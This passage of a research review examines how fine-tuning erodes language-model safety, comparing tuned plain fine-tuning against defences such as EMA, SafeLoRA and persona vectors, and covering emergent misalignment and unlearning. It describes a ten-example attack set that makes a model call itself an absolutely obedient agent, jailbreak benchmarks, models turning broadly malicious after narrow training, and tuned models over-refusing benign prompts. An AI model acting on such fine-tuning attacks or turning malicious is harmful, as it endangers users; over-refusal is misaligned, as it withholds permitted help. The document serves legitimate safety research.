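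They measured safety on 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench test and scored the answers in two ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list, such as "I cannot", "illegal" or even "Hello!". GPT-4o also rated each answer from 1 to 5. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of general questions whose answers a judge model rates from 1 to 10.

They compared the best plain run with two defences. Rehearsal mixes safety examples into the training data. EMA (exponential moving average), their own method, keeps a running average of the model's weights during training and needs no safety data. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Lower is better for harmful responses and for the judge's score.

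| | Dolly: harmful responses | Dolly: judge's score | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: harmful responses | Alpaca: judge's score | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, default settings | 15.96% | 1.594 | 4.46 | 18.46% | 1.634 | 4.98 |
| Plain, best tuned run | 4.62% | 1.338 | 4.89 | 8.08% | 1.340 | 4.67 |
| Rehearsal | 4.81% | 1.421 | 4.30 | 9.81% | 1.552 | 4.97 |
| EMA | 2.70% | 1.024 | 4.33 | 3.08% | 1.052 | 5.38 |

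The choice of dataset mattered more than the settings. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on samples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, the harmful response rate was 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. They found that ORCA resembles safety data slightly more than Alpaca and Dolly do, but they consider the similarity too low to explain the result. Alpaca also resembles safety data more than Dolly does, yet it did more damage to safety.

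### How much of the gain tuning recovers

Measured by keyword matching, the recovered share for EMA is 0.86 on Dolly and 0.67 on Alpaca. For rehearsal, it is 1.02 on Dolly and 1.20 on Alpaca, so a well-tuned plain run did at least as well as adding safety data. The Dolly result for rehearsal is effectively a tie, because 4.62% and 4.81% of 520 prompts differ by only one answer (24 versus 25).

The judge's scores are less favourable to tuning, with a recovered share for EMA of only 0.45 on Dolly and 0.51 on Alpaca, and they are probably more accurate than keyword matching. On Dolly, keyword matching found 24 harmful answers from the tuned model. Even if the judge had given all of them a 5, they would have raised the average score only 0.18 above the minimum of 1, but the actual average was 0.34 above it. The judge must therefore have scored many answers that contained a "safe" phrase above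 1. Keyword matching made the opposite error with EMA. It found 14 harmful answers, but the judge's average was only 0.02 above the minimum, so most of those 14 must have been harmless. Kim and colleagues print one such answer, in which the EMA model tells the user not to spread fake news but uses none of the listed phrases.

Tuning the training settings also protected against a deliberate attack. Qi and colleagues built a set of ten examples, none of them openly harmful, that teach a model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent. After training on this set with default settings, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 45.77% of the prompts. The rate was zero with the best tuned settings, as it was with EMA.

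Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned two other small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-3B, on Dolly and added three safety tests. SafetyInstruct contains additional harmful instructions, RealToxicityPrompts contains text openings that can lead a model to continue offensively, and WildJailbreak contains prompts that disguise a harmful request. The table shows the recovered shares for EMA, calculated from their figures.

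| Safety test | Llama-2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Phi-3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| SafetyInstruct | 0.77 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | −0.27 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.43 | 1.31 | 0.47 |

(The AdvBench share for Llama-2 is 0.84 here instead of 0.86 because EMA's rate is 2.50% in this comparison and 2.70% in the other, a difference of one prompt.)

The shares are high for direct harmful requests but much less consistent on other tests. On RealToxicityPrompts, tuning made Llama-2 slightly worse. On WildJailbreak, tuning beat EMA for Qwen but recovered less than half of EMA's gain for the other two models. None of the models was safe on that test, where the tuned models answered 49% to 67% of the disguised requests and the EMA models answered 37% to 71%.

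A high recovered share can also hide a large difference in risk. On AdvBench, tuning lowered Phi's harmful response rate from 49.04% to 18.27%, while EMA lowered it to 1.54%. Tuning therefore achieved 65% of EMA's reduction in percentage points, but the tuned model still gave about twelve times as many harmful answers as the EMA model.

### What the tuned models lost

The tuned models also answered fewer harmless requests. WildJailbreak includes benign prompts that look suspicious. Llama-2 complied with 80.48% of them after default fine-tuning but only 74.76% after the best tuned run. For Qwen the rate fell from 88.57% to 80.00%, and for Phi from 82.86% to 77.62%. With EMA, the rate fell by only about half a point for Llama-2, one point for Qwen and four for Phi.

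A-GEM, a method from research on how models forget old tasks, had the lowest rates of harmful answers in many of these tests. It checks each training step against a stored set of safety examples and, if the step would increase the loss on them, removes the conflicting part of the step. A-GEM and EMA each beat the tuned plain run in ten of the twelve combinations of model and safety test. But A-GEM needs safety data, and Llama-2 trained with A-GEM complied with only 67.62% of the benign prompts.

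Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 with LoRA, still with no defence added. The LoRA model's harmful response rate on AdvBench was 3.72%, lower than that of the best run that trained all the weights. This raises the recovered share from 0.84 to 0.91. The LoRA model also did better than the tuned run on WildJailbreak, at 44.40% against 48.85%. Its compliance with benign prompts was 73.33%, slightly lower again. A paper's reported gain can therefore depend on whether its plain baseline trains all the weights or only an adapter.

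### The safety basin

Kim and colleagues explain their results using the safety basin, a concept from earlier work. The basin is a region around the original weights in which the model still refuses harmful requests. Large or erratic updates move the model out of the basin, while small, steady ones keep it inside. The region in which the model remains useful is wider, so fine-tuning can destroy safety without visible damage to performance.

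As evidence, they added random noise to the original model's weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model had lost its safety, while its usefulness was declining only slowly. They also found that models whose weights had moved further during fine-tuning tended to give more harmful answers. When they blended a fine-tuned model half and half with the original, the harmful response rate fell below 3%.

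These experiments make it plausible that distance matters, but distance alone can't easily explain the ORCA result unless ORCA moved the weights much less. An experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* also suggests that the data matters. Under the same training procedure, a small Llama model lost far less safety when trained on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions than when trained on the original answers.

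Later work suggests that direction matters as well. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defined a "danger direction" as the change in weights from training a model on harmful data. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and found that it kept drifting in that direction. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 at first, then dropped below 1 even as the drift slowed. This looks like a model leaving a basin, though Wang and colleagues criticize earlier studies for measuring only the size of the change.

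*AsFT*, which proposes a defence based on the same idea, describes the basin as narrow. It uses the difference in weights between an aligned model and an unaligned one as a reference direction. Moving along this direction preserved safety, while moving at right angles to it quickly destroyed safety. This fits the noise experiment, since random noise in billions of dimensions is almost entirely at right angles to any given direction. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* is more optimistic. It argues that fine-tuning shifts safe behaviour to parts of the network with less influence, rather than erasing it, and that a repair method can restore it from there.

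If safety depends on the direction in which fine-tuning moves the model, tuning the learning rate and batch size can only partly preserve it, because these settings mainly control how far the model moves. A defence that changes the direction could then have a real advantage over even the best plain run.

### Was this comparison fair?

Unlike most safety papers, Kim and colleagues tuned the plain baseline and printed the result next to their own method. But they describe no validation set, so they probably chose the best run by the same scores they report. Some of the tuned run's advantage over the default may therefore be luck. Luck can't explain a fall from 83 harmful answers to 24, but it could account for much of the gap between the tuned run's 24 and EMA's 14. They give only one figure per method on each test, and the random seed alone can change the result a lot. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers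 Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, one model's harmfulness score after four epochs on Dolly ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

The usefulness scores are noisy too. For the default run on Dolly, one of Kim's tables gives an MT-Bench score of 3.88 and another gives 4.46, with the same harmful response rate in both. That gap is larger than the gap between the default and tuned runs. MT-Bench also tests general abilities that a chat model has before fine-tuning, so a model that learned almost nothing from Dolly could still get a good score.

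Kim and colleagues' default settings are another problem. They say they used the same settings as Qi and colleagues, but Qi and colleagues used a batch size of 128 for harmless data and had already reported that smaller batches and higher learning rates tend to damage safety more. The 16.1% that Qi and colleagues published for Alpaca came from the settings officially recommended for Llama-2, so it is not a sign of careless tuning. Some of the improvement that Kim and colleagues report may come from correcting a poor batch size in their own default.

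Kim and colleagues don't seem to have searched for the best settings for the rival defences. They tested L2 regularization, a penalty on large changes to the weights, which lowered the harmful response rate only from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and left it unchanged at 18.46% on Alpaca. If staying close to the original weights preserves safety, a strong enough penalty should work, so the one they used was most likely too weak. Rehearsal and A-GEM also have settings that affect the balance between safety and usefulness, such as the number of safety examples. The recovered share of 1.02 for rehearsal on Dolly therefore compares a tuned baseline with a defence that may be under-tuned.

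EMA had at least a small search. After each training step, it updates the average with a weight η:

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

According to the description of the experiments, η was fixed at 0.1. But the separate test of η covers 0.01, 0.25 and 0.4, and the row for 0.25 matches the main Dolly result exactly, with 2.70% harmful responses and an MT-Bench score of 4.33. The main result therefore probably used 0.25, and that value was probably chosen using the reported scores. The choice matters because the harmful response rate was 10.19% with η at 0.01, while at 0.4 it was zero but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29.

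The EMA formula also does not seem to explain how harmful responses fell from 16% to 3%. After t steps, the original weights count for only η^t of the average. With η at 0.25, that is about one millionth after ten steps, and one epoch on Dolly takes about 900. The average would be practically identical to the current weights and could hardly be any safer. If each new step instead starts from the average, the formula only shrinks every step by a quarter, which is the same as lowering the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.000015. The code may have mixed the original weights back in at every step, which would preserve safety well. But with η at 0.25, it would also keep the model within about three steps' distance of its starting point, leaving it little room to learn. Until someone checks this, it is unclear whether EMA improves fine-tuning or mostly reduces how far the model is tuned.

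### Later tests of plain fine-tuning

No independent group appears to have repeated this comparison. The closest check on the claim that good settings largely prevent the damage is *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, which trained LoRA adapters with settings that should be gentle (a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64). Harmfulness still rose substantially for both models and both datasets. The rates aren't comparable with Kim's because the test included milder categories than AdvBench, such as unqualified medical or legal advice, but the result suggests that sensible settings do not reliably keep a model safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models answered more than 52% of harmful prompts after full fine-tuning on only 100 harmless Alpaca examples, even though these were chosen because their gradients conflicted least with safety.

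Although it shares four authors with Kim's study, *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) went back to a fixed baseline. It tested six methods for reducing forgetting, but included neither EMA nor a tuned plain run. The plain baseline used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 5. The learning rate is higher and the batch smaller than Kim's default, and both changes tend to make a model less safe.

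The usefulness measure is better, however, because Alssum and colleagues test the model on the task it was trained for. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the plain model answered 66.0% of harmful prompts and solved 24.8% of the test problems. With DER, which replays stored safety prompts and keeps the model's outputs on them close to the original ones, the model answered 0.5% of harmful prompts and solved 22.0% of the test problems. If tuning the plain model achieved 86% of this reduction in harmful answers, as it did for EMA on Dolly, the model would still answer about 10% of harmful prompts. The share could easily be higher or lower. Alssum and colleagues started from a base model that they had made safe with 10,000 examples, and its safety may be more fragile than that of Meta's chat model.

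*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) tunes the competing defences but not the plain fine-tuning baseline. It tries three settings for each defence and picks the one with the lowest harmfulness score among those that lower task accuracy by at most 1%. On a conversation summary task, the setting chosen for the defence SafeDelta had a harmfulness score of 13.0 and an accuracy of 48.6. Plain fine-tuning, which was run with only one setting, had a harmfulness score of 62.0 and an accuracy of 49.3. The same rule would have allowed a plain run with a lower learning rate to lose 0.7 points of accuracy too, but how much safer that run would have been is unknown.

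## SafeLoRA and defences against emergent misalignment: which score the tuning maximizes

CMA-ES ranks trials by a single score, so it needs a rule that combines safety and task accuracy. The rule in the last example picks the safest setting that loses at most 1% of task accuracy. Different rules can select different settings from the same runs, as in the earlier example of three penalty strengths, and can also select different winners when two methods are compared.

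### How SafeLoRA edits an adapter

LoRA adds a matrix ΔW = ABᵀ to a frozen weight matrix. A and B are narrow matrices with r columns each, where r is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a way to repair such adapters without further training or safety data. For each layer, the method subtracts the unaligned base model's weights from the chat model's to get V, the change made by alignment training. From V it builds a matrix C, which is meant to keep only the part of an update that lies along the directions in V. It then measures the cosine similarity between the adapter's update ΔW and CΔW, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW in that layer. Otherwise ΔW is kept.

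The exact formula is the standard projection, C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Hsu and colleagues also give a shortcut, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which takes 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2 and did slightly better in their tests. The shortcut also rescales the update, so it isn't a true projection. If V is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the shortcut multiplies the update by ‖V‖/4,096, which is close to zero for any plausible V. Some of SafeLoRA's effect may therefore come from shrinking the adapter in the selected layers, and a lower learning rate might have some of the same effect.

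The threshold τ is SafeLoRA's main hyperparameter. When τ is zero, the method edits no layers and is identical to plain LoRA. Hsu and colleagues got a good balance by editing about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat but up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the right amount of editing depends on the model. *SafeMERGE* (2025), a later paper that uses SafeLoRA as a baseline, tuned τ between 0.1 and 1.0.

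In the original paper, Hsu and colleagues were less careful with one of their baselines. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training data, and its inventors had found that a share of 3% helps. Hsu and colleagues added ten safety examples in every experiment, which made up only 0.9% of the data when they trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples.

### One set of runs, two ways to choose

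*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) compares LoRA with SafeLoRA under both kinds of selection. It points out that developers normally choose settings by task performance, which safety papers often neglect.

They fine-tuned four models (Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) on five datasets. A program can check the answers for four of these: GSM8K, the multiple-choice science questions of ARC, the harder science questions of Science10k and the yes-or-no reading questions of BoolQ. The fifth is Alpaca. They tried adapter ranks of 16 and 64, and put the adapters either on two attention matrices per layer or on all linear layers. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which gives 20 checkpoints per method for each model and dataset. The harmfulness score is the share of answers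 to 1,840 harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flags as unsafe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues report the most accurate checkpoint for LoRA, and both the most accurate and the safest checkpoints for SafeLoRA. Each cell below gives accuracy, then harmfulness.

| | Qwen 4B on GSM8K | Llama 8B on GSM8K | Qwen 8B on Science10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.7% / 27.0% | 45.9% / 5.1% | 23.7% / 6.8% |
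| LoRA, most accurate | 72.8% / 8.5% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 77.7% / 5.7% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 79.1% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 75.9% / 9.7% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 78.1% / 6.6% | 49.7% / 2.5% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

For Qwen 4B, SafeLoRA does better on both measures under either rule. For Llama 8B, the result depends on the rule. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint more than halves harmfulness and lowers accuracy by less than one point, which most developers would accept. The safest checkpoint lowers harmfulness by another 0.7 points, but it also lowers accuracy by 18 more points, which removes most of the benefit of fine-tuning. For Qwen 8B, SafeLoRA does worse on both measures under either rule, although the difference in harmfulness for the safest checkpoint is only 16 answers and could be due to chance.

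SafeLoRA's advantage over LoRA depends on whether settings are chosen for safety or for accuracy. When they are chosen for safety, SafeLoRA is less harmful in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and checkable dataset. When they are chosen for accuracy, it is less harmful in ten, more harmful in four and practically level in two.

The better of these two results comes from an unequal comparison, because nobody chose the LoRA checkpoint for safety. The table lacks a row for the safest of the 20 LoRA checkpoints, so readers can't calculate how much of SafeLoRA's safety gain a developer could get from plain LoRA just by choosing the checkpoint for safety.

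SafeLoRA was also at a disadvantage. Even with settings chosen for accuracy, it was less accurate than LoRA in 11 of 16 cases. By the inclusion argument of Choi and colleagues, that shouldn't happen after a good search, since SafeLoRA with τ at zero is LoRA. Vishnubhotla and colleagues selected over rank, layers and epochs, but don't list τ among the settings they varied. They also fixed the learning rate at 0.0002 for both methods, following a software library's recommendation. A search over τ would probably have removed most of the accuracy loss but reduced safety somewhat.

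### What the safety score measures

Some of SafeLoRA's largest gains have little to do with safety. After training on ARC, where the correct answer is always a single letter, models tended to answer even harmful prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard flagged many of these answers as unsafe. It also flagged the answer of a Llama model trained on BoolQ, which replied only "FALSE" when asked how to destroy the evidence of a killing.

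The harmfulness of Qwen 4B after LoRA training on ARC was 48.7%, compared with 5.8% for the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint. Much of that gap probably comes from SafeLoRA keeping the model able to write sentences, which is useful but isn't what the score is meant to measure. Keyword matching would also count a single-letter answer as harmful, because it contains no refusal phrase. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the answers next to the safety score, since high perplexity suggests incoherent text. A tuner could go further and rank any trial with incoherent answers last.

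Even when a model's answers are coherent, two judges can favour different settings. For the smallest Llama model trained on Alpaca, harmfulness as judged by Llama Guard fell between the first and fifth epochs, while compliance rose according to a second classifier, which only checks whether the model complied with the request. A tuner choosing the number of epochs would therefore train for longer with the first judge than with the second. Safety results also depend on the choice of prompts. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

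Seth and colleagues found an even larger disagreement between benchmarks in their SafeTune library. One Llama model fine-tuned on medical data refused 79.5% of the prompts in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench. They average seven benchmarks so that the score depends less on any one. Averaging also makes the score harder to exploit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), methods developed against a single safety benchmark hardly improved unseen benchmarks on average.

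Repeated measurements of the same model also differ. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* ran the same 440 harmful prompts five times on the same checkpoints, at a sampling temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). Results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, enough that chance in a single measurement could change a researcher's conclusion. Given the same request for insults against Asian students, one fine-tuned model scolded the user in one answer and wrote the insults in another. The paper suggests that reviewers should sometimes prefer five runs of one model to single runs of five models. During tuning, part of the difference between two trials can therefore come from the sampling of answers, in addition to the random effect of the training seed.

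The same paper warns about comparing runs with different numbers of training steps, which easily happens when one dataset is larger than another. A defence that mixes in extra safety data has the same problem, because it trains for more steps than its baseline unless someone corrects for it.

### A shared recipe with matched steps

SafeTune makes that correction by giving each defence that acts during training its own undefended run with the same number of steps. Every model gets the same basic recipe: LoRA with a rank of 16 on the attention matrices, a learning rate of 0.00002, a batch size of 16, one epoch and one fixed seed. Seth and colleagues applied this recipe to 16 combinations of four models and five kinds of data.

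With this control, the defences LookAhead, TAR, LISA, SPPFT, AsFT, Surgery and SAP barely beat plain fine-tuning. They also failed to carry over to other model families, where the defended models refused at most 22% of harmful prompts. This suggests that some published gains depended on the original papers' models and settings. Seth and colleagues describe no search over each method's own settings for this comparison, so the results don't prove that the methods are bad.

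One of their case studies shows how much such a search can matter. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 medical consultations, then tried to restore its safety with Task Arithmetic. This method computes how alignment training changes a model's weights and adds α times that change to the damaged model.

| | HarmBench refusals | Medical exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.0% | 52.5% |
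| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Task Arithmetic, full strength | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Task Arithmetic, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| SafeMerge, threshold 0.95 | 72.0% | 53.1% |

At full strength, Task Arithmetic was far worse than no repair, but at α = 0.2 it tied with SafeMerge, the best method, on refusals. A paper that used the full-strength version as a baseline could report a very large gain for almost any competing method.

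SafeTune's main score, the average refusal rate, also rises when a model refuses more of everything. The original Llama 8B refused 80.3% of the harmful prompts on average, while the version repaired with Task Arithmetic after mathematics training refused 96.7%. That increase may be a real improvement or just a greater tendency to refuse any prompt. Seth and colleagues measure refusals of harmless prompts separately, and anyone tuning for the refusal rate would need to include them in the score being maximized.

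### Emergent misalignment and the strength of each defence

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm to someone asking for everyday advice.

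In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared defences that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. A judge model then scored the answers to general questions (broad misalignment) and to new questions from the training domain (narrow misalignment). A good defence keeps broad misalignment low. It also keeps narrow misalignment high, because the narrow behaviour stands in for whatever the customer wants the model to learn.

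They tested five kinds of defence:

- **KL penalty.** Training minimizes the usual loss plus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original's.
- **LDIFS.** A similar penalty, but on changes in the model's internal activations.
- **Persona vector.** Researchers compute an "evil" direction from the activations and add α times this vector during training. The bad trait is then already present, so the weights have less reason to learn it. After training, they remove the vector.
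- **Inoculation prompting.** The same idea in words. During training, the prompt tells the model that it is malicious.
- **Interleaving.** Ordinary, well-behaved examples go into the training data. In the best version, Interleaving++, these are examples that misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned model does, with refusals filtered out.

Kaczér and colleagues tried four or five strengths for all of these except the prompt, and their appendix explains each choice, which few papers do. Their objective differed between methods. They set λ to 0.1 because this removed over 90% of broad misalignment and still allowed some narrow learning. For the persona vector, they chose α = 5, the largest value tested, because it reduced broad misalignment most. For interleaving, they chose 5% extra data because more data costs more.

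LDIFS was probably tested at penalty strengths that were too low. Broad misalignment stayed close to that of plain fine-tuning at all five strengths, from 0.01 to 1, so even the strongest penalty had almost no effect. Values of 10 or 100 might have worked, so the published result is weak evidence about how good LDIFS is.

The chosen strengths worked less well when reused on a model with 32 billion parameters. On the medical data, narrow misalignment was 64% after plain fine-tuning. The persona vector at α = 5 reduced it to 3%, blocking nearly all of the learning. On the smaller model, the same strength had reduced it from 52% to 30%. Interleaving++ was too weak with 5% extra data, which left broad misalignment on the larger model at 7.9%. It took 50% extra data to bring that down to 0.4%.

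### Three objectives on the same runs

Because Kaczér and colleagues published the results for every strength, anyone can retune their defences for a different objective. The table shows the results of doing this for the medical data and the smaller model. Each cell gives the method's best score and the strength that achieves it. After plain fine-tuning, narrow misalignment was 51.7%, broad misalignment was 19.8%, and 11.2% of the general answers were incoherent.

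| Objective | KL penalty | Persona vector | Interleaving++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest broad misalignment | **0.0** (λ = 0.3) | 0.2 (α = 5) | 0.1 (50%) |
| Lowest broad misalignment, keeping 90% of narrow learning | 10.3 (λ = 0.03) | 1.5 (α = 1.5) | **0.1** (50%) |
| Highest narrow minus broad | 42.3 (λ = 0.03) | 50.1 (α = 1) | **51.0** (50%) |
| Highest narrow minus broad minus incoherent | 39.4 (λ = 0.03) | **47.3** (α = 1) | 40.3 (5%) |

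Each of the three methods scores highest on at least one of the four objectives. The KL penalty does best if only safety counts, but at that strength the model has learned almost nothing. The persona vector does best when the objective penalizes incoherent answers, although with the published α = 5 it would have scored 27.6 and come last. Interleaving++ scores highest on the other two objectives.

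Small gaps in this table are weak evidence, because each score comes from a single run. Raising α from 1.5 to 2 increased broad misalignment from 1.5% to 2.5%, when it should have reduced it, so chance can probably shift these figures by about one percentage point. The persona vector can keep 90% of narrow learning on the code data, where it has the lowest broad misalignment of the three methods, but it can't do so on the legal and security data at any strength tested.

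The last two objectives are weighted sums. Their results depend on the chosen weights, and they can miss good compromises. Suppose a search produces three models with harmful response rates of 2%, 8% and 12% and accuracies of 60%, 66% and 80%. If w is the weight on harmfulness relative to accuracy, the middle model beats the first only when w is below 1 and beats the last only when w is above 3.5. No value of w meets both conditions, so the middle model is never selected, even though it is the right choice for a developer who accepts harmful response rates up to 10%.

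A capability floor, as in the second row, avoids both problems. It also combines easily with CMA-ES, which uses only the order of the trials. The researcher ranks all trials that meet the floor by safety and places the others below them, sorted by how far they fall short. However, a small change in the floor can exclude a method. On the security data, the KL penalty with λ = 0.03 misses the 90% floor by 0.02 points. Excluding that run raises the method's best broad misalignment from 13.8% to 19.6%.

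The remaining option is to compare whole trade-off curves, with safety on one axis and task performance on the other. One method is clearly better if its curve lies above the other's everywhere. If the curves cross, the better method depends on what the developer needs, and the plot shows where the preference changes. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods this way in *Selective Generalization*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and gave the defences about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

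A simple KL penalty and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, had the best curves. SafeLoRA did worse than the other methods, and O-LoRA did so poorly that the plots leave it out. Just mixing the 300 examples into the training data didn't help. Giving them more weight improved general behaviour, but the model learned less of its task.

This seems to contradict Kaczér and colleagues, whose KL penalty did worse than well-chosen extra data. A likely reason is that the two penalties act on different text. Kaczér and colleagues apply theirs to the training data, so it directly resists the behaviour the model is supposed to learn. Azarbal and colleagues apply theirs to a separate set of good answers, which leaves the model freer to learn the task. The extra data also differed. In Kaczér's experiments, 5% extra data was only about 270 examples, but they were randomly chosen everyday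 instructions, and they cut broad misalignment on the medical data from 19.8% to 4.4%. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing when they used a more varied set of safety examples, so their mixing baseline may have lost mainly because of the data they first used.

In a second experiment, they trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic examples that made it more likely to agree with users' mistakes. The KL penalty looked promising again, but gradient projection, which removes the part of each training step that conflicts with the good examples, did best. Gradient projection has no obvious strength setting to vary, so it appears as one point instead of a curve. The error bars were wide even with six seeds, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

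Measuring a curve at five strengths per method takes at least five times as many runs as scoring one strength, and the best learning rate may differ at each strength. With a small budget, fixing a floor before the search is probably better.

### When a safety method also improves the task

A method that improves both safety and task performance wins under any of these objectives. SafeLoRA improved both for Qwen 4B on GSM8K. In SafeTune, the SafeGrad/Vaccine defence scored 8.9 points higher than plain fine-tuning on GSM8K and 10.1 points higher on a test of professional law, and SafeLoRA matched the GSM8K gain.

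These results may reflect a poor plain recipe as well as good defences. A safety defence should not in itself make a model better at arithmetic. If restraining the training improves the task score, the training was probably doing some damage, and a gentler plain run might have avoided it. This is an inference, since none of these studies tuned the plain run's learning rate.

Kaczér and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, and its accuracy rose from 90.7% to 93.7% when they mixed in 20% ordinary data. The test had only 100 questions, and scores varied by two or three points between seeds, so the gain is no larger than the noise and doesn't need explaining.

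Their result on FoQA, a set of questions in Faroese, is much stronger. Plain fine-tuning reached 40.7% on average over five seeds, and training with the persona vector reached 48.9%. The standard deviations were 0.7 and 0.2 points. The score also rose steadily with the strength of the vector:

| Persona vector strength α | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoQA score | 40.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 48.9% |

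Kaczér and colleagues tentatively suggest that the vector may prevent overfitting. The plain recipe gives some reason to suspect overly large updates instead. It trains for only one epoch, which makes ordinary overfitting less likely, and its LoRA variant multiplies the adapter by 64/√32, or about 11.3, whereas standard LoRA with the same settings would multiply it by 64/32, or 2. The KL penalty, which directly limits how far the model moves, also raised the FoQA score, from 41.6% to 44.6% in a single run.

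Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original can also reveal a poor fine-tuning recipe. In SafeTune's medical case, accuracy on the exam questions fell from 52.5% to 50.6% after plain fine-tuning, so a repair that moved the model back toward its original weights could easily raise it. The training data were conversations, which may not prepare a model well for an exam. The result for Qwen 4B on GSM8K is less clear, because plain fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 57.7% to 72.8%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that differences in answer format may have led them to underestimate some models. Fine-tuning may have taught Qwen the expected format while slightly harming its reasoning, and SafeLoRA may have undone some of that harm.

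The decisive test of whether the recipe was too aggressive would be to rerun plain fine-tuning with several lower learning rates, or to multiply the finished adapter by a half or a quarter, which needs no retraining. If plain LoRA then reached 79% on GSM8K with Qwen 4B, SafeLoRA's advantage in accuracy would come from the recipe, and some of its advantage in safety might disappear too, as it did when Kim and colleagues tuned plain fine-tuning. If no gentler run came close to 79%, the advantage in accuracy would come from the defence. The recipe can't have been too aggressive for every model and dataset, because SafeLoRA lowered the accuracy of Qwen 8B on Science10k at the same learning rate.

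## Unlearning hazardous or private knowledge: methods tuned one by one

Unlearning means training a model to lose chosen knowledge, such as someone's personal details or facts useful for building weapons, while keeping the rest. It uses a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains material to keep. Papers compare each new method with older unlearning methods rather than with plain fine-tuning, which isn't a useful baseline because it doesn't aim to remove anything. The older methods all have their own hyperparameters.

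Unlearning papers repeatedly use three benchmarks. In TOFU, a model first learns 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. RWKU tests whether a model can forget real public figures. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model that has forgotten the subject should score about 25%, the same as guessing.

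### The main losses

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software library for comparing unlearning methods, writes the losses in a common form. Let ℓ_f be the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set and ℓ_r the same loss on the retain set. Gradient ascent minimizes −ℓ_f, which makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Since ℓ_f has no upper limit, training can keep raising it until the model can no longer produce coherent text. Only a low learning rate or a small number of steps protects against this.

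Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds the retain set:

L = −γ ℓ_f + α ℓ_r

The ratio α/γ sets the balance between retention and forgetting. If it is too low, the model breaks, and if it is too high, the model forgets nothing.

NPO, which Yousefpour and colleagues used as a baseline for RepBend, also limits the forgetting term. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to an answer in the forget set, p₀ the probability before unlearning, and σ the logistic function:

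L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀)) + α ℓ_r

With r = p/p₀, the gradient of the first term is the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes less likely. When the answer is a million times less likely than at the start, the factor is 0.67 for β = 0.05, 0.40 for β = 0.1 and 0.002 for β = 0.5. NPO with a small β is therefore close to GradDiff, while a large β may stop it before the model has forgotten enough. SimNPO, a later variant, replaces p₀ with a fixed margin and averages over the length of the answer.

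RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's activations at one chosen layer:

L = ‖h_f − c u‖² + α ‖h_r − h_r⁰‖²

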